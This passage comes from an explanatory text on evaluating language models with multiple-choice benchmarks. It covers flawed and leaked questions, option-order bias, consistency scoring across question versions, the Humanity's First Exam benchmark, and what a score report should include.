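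BenchMarker also searches the web for each question. The researchers ran it on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, and by that standard BenchMarker flagged every HellaSwag question and more than 90% of questions in seven of the benchmarks. Questions from real student exams broke fewer rules but were more often available online.

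They then compared the average scores of ten models on flagged and unflagged questions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more writing errors, average over benchmarks | 75% | 84% |
| Two or more writing errors, SuperGPQA | 45% | 57% |
| Found online, average over benchmarks | 78% | 76% |
| Found online, MMLU | 85% | 75% |

Models scored lower on badly written questions in all 11 benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The writing may have confused them, but difficult questions could also be harder to write clearly. Balepur and colleagues take the higher accuracy on questions found online as a sign that exposure inflates scores. This is plausible for MMLU, but models did slightly worse on the questions found online in eight of the 12 benchmarks, so the evidence for a general effect is weak.

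Removing the questions with writing errors changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third to first, GPT-5 from first to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. These changes were larger than removing the same number of questions at random would normally produce, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by only 0.3 points.

BenchMarker is useful for choosing which questions to review, but not reliable enough to delete questions automatically. Its best models agreed with human reviewers on 81% to 82% of the writing checks on AI benchmarks, while a checker that never reported an error would have agreed on 74%.

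Automatic repair is even less reliable. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B TruthfulQA questions with a list of their errors and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. Benchmark makers therefore have to recheck the questions after each round of repairs.

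Even a well-written question can contain cues that no rule covers, such as the differences in phrasing that the options-only classifier learned. Good writing doesn't remove option-order bias either, so testers still need to present the options in several orders or apply a correction such as PriDe or the reversal product.

### Scoring by consistency

A tester who has several versions of each question can give credit only when a model gets all of them right. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each version correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets five versions right is

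> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Requiring a model to answer all five versions of a question correctly nearly eliminates credit from blind guessing. On four-option questions, a guesser has a 25% chance of getting one version right but about a 0.1% chance of getting all five right.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because some questions are harder than others. All four models below average 90% on a single version, but their consistency scores differ widely:

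| Where the errors fall | One version | All five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same 10% of questions | 90% | 90% |
| Half the questions always right, half right 80% of the time | 90% | 66% |
| Independently on every question | 90% | 59% |
| Never twice on the same question | 90% | 50% |

The first model has a definite gap in what it can do, while the last can solve every question but is unreliable on half of them. The ordinary score doesn't distinguish them.

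Consistency scoring catches a shortcut only if following the cue gives a wrong answer in at least one version of the question. So besides reordering the options, the tester should attach the cue to a wrong answer in one version, or change a condition so that a memorized solution no longer works.

The tester also has to score correctness, because a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Lunardi and colleagues found that, among the smaller models they tested, the ones that changed their answers least across paraphrases tended to be the least accurate. They could not fully explain this. One likely reason is that some models always chose the same option number, which would explain why six of the weakest had almost identical scores to one another on all six benchmarks.

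A consistency score depends heavily on the number and quality of the versions of each problem. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. It answered only 38.2% of the problems correctly under every phrasing, but 99.2% under at least one. Requiring success on every phrasing also makes the score sensitive to faulty rewrites. If 2% of rewrites accidentally changed a problem's answer, a perfect model would pass only 67% of the problems with 20 rewrites each. Two consistency scores are comparable only if they use the same number of versions and similar checks for faulty rewrites.

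*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes revised versions of existing benchmarks on which a reliable model should score 100%. Six of them cover mathematics, from single operations to high school problems. The paper proposes finding the hardest benchmark that a model passes without errors. That standard makes sense only if the answer key has no mistakes, since one wrong answer in the key would fail a model that answered every question correctly.

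### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies consistency scoring to tasks that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related versions of the same task.

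The researchers tested 18 models. The five best got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family. But they were right every time, across repeated runs and all the versions in a family, for only 86% of the families on average, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

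Four runs of each of four prompts would make 16 answers per family. A model that was right 97% of the time, and whose errors were independent, would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The 86% figure is much higher, so the models' errors must have clustered in certain families.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the cause is usually not the kind of shortcut that altered riddles reveal. A model that misjudges which mugs are steaming may still be answering the question as asked. Extra reasoning helped much less with these prompts than with text. A low consistency score shows that a model is unreliable on a task, but testers have to examine the wrong answers to find out why.

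The score also doesn't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had failed it in four tries. This filter keeps the test from being too easy to be useful, but it overrepresents tasks that such models tend to fail. The researchers released only about 20% of the prompts, which should make it harder for future models to memorize the rest.

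### What a report of a score should state

A single percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a score. Parupudi recommends giving a range and describing the full setup, with the scoring method first. The other tests for shortcuts add a few more figures. For an invented model on an invented test of 1,000 four-option questions, a careful report might read:

| What to state | Example |
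|---|---|
| Setup | Model version, amount of reasoning, full prompt, no demonstrations, letter taken from the written answer |
| Score and sampling error | 84%, plus or minus 2.3 points |
| Effect of order | 82% to 85% over four rotations, with a flip rate of 12% |
| Options alone | 38%, where chance is 25% |
| Without options | 71% by answer matching on the 600 questions that are clear without a list, compared with 86% on the same questions with options |
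| Consistency | 82% on an average version, 61% on all five versions |
| Answer key | Three errors in a checked sample of 100 questions |

The fifth row is the most informative about how the model would handle ordinary requests. Random guessing on the questions it couldn't answer would raise its score from 71% to about 78%, so having the options raised the score roughly 8 points more than guessing would. The 38% in the row above shows only that cues are available.

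The sampling error covers only the choice of questions, not the effects of the prompt or the scoring method, which can be much larger. Evaluators who rank two models should test both in the same setups and report the number of setups in which the first model wins.

For a public benchmark, the report should also give the date the questions went online and the model's score on comparable questions written after its training. Without that comparison, high scores in every row of the table could still come from memory.
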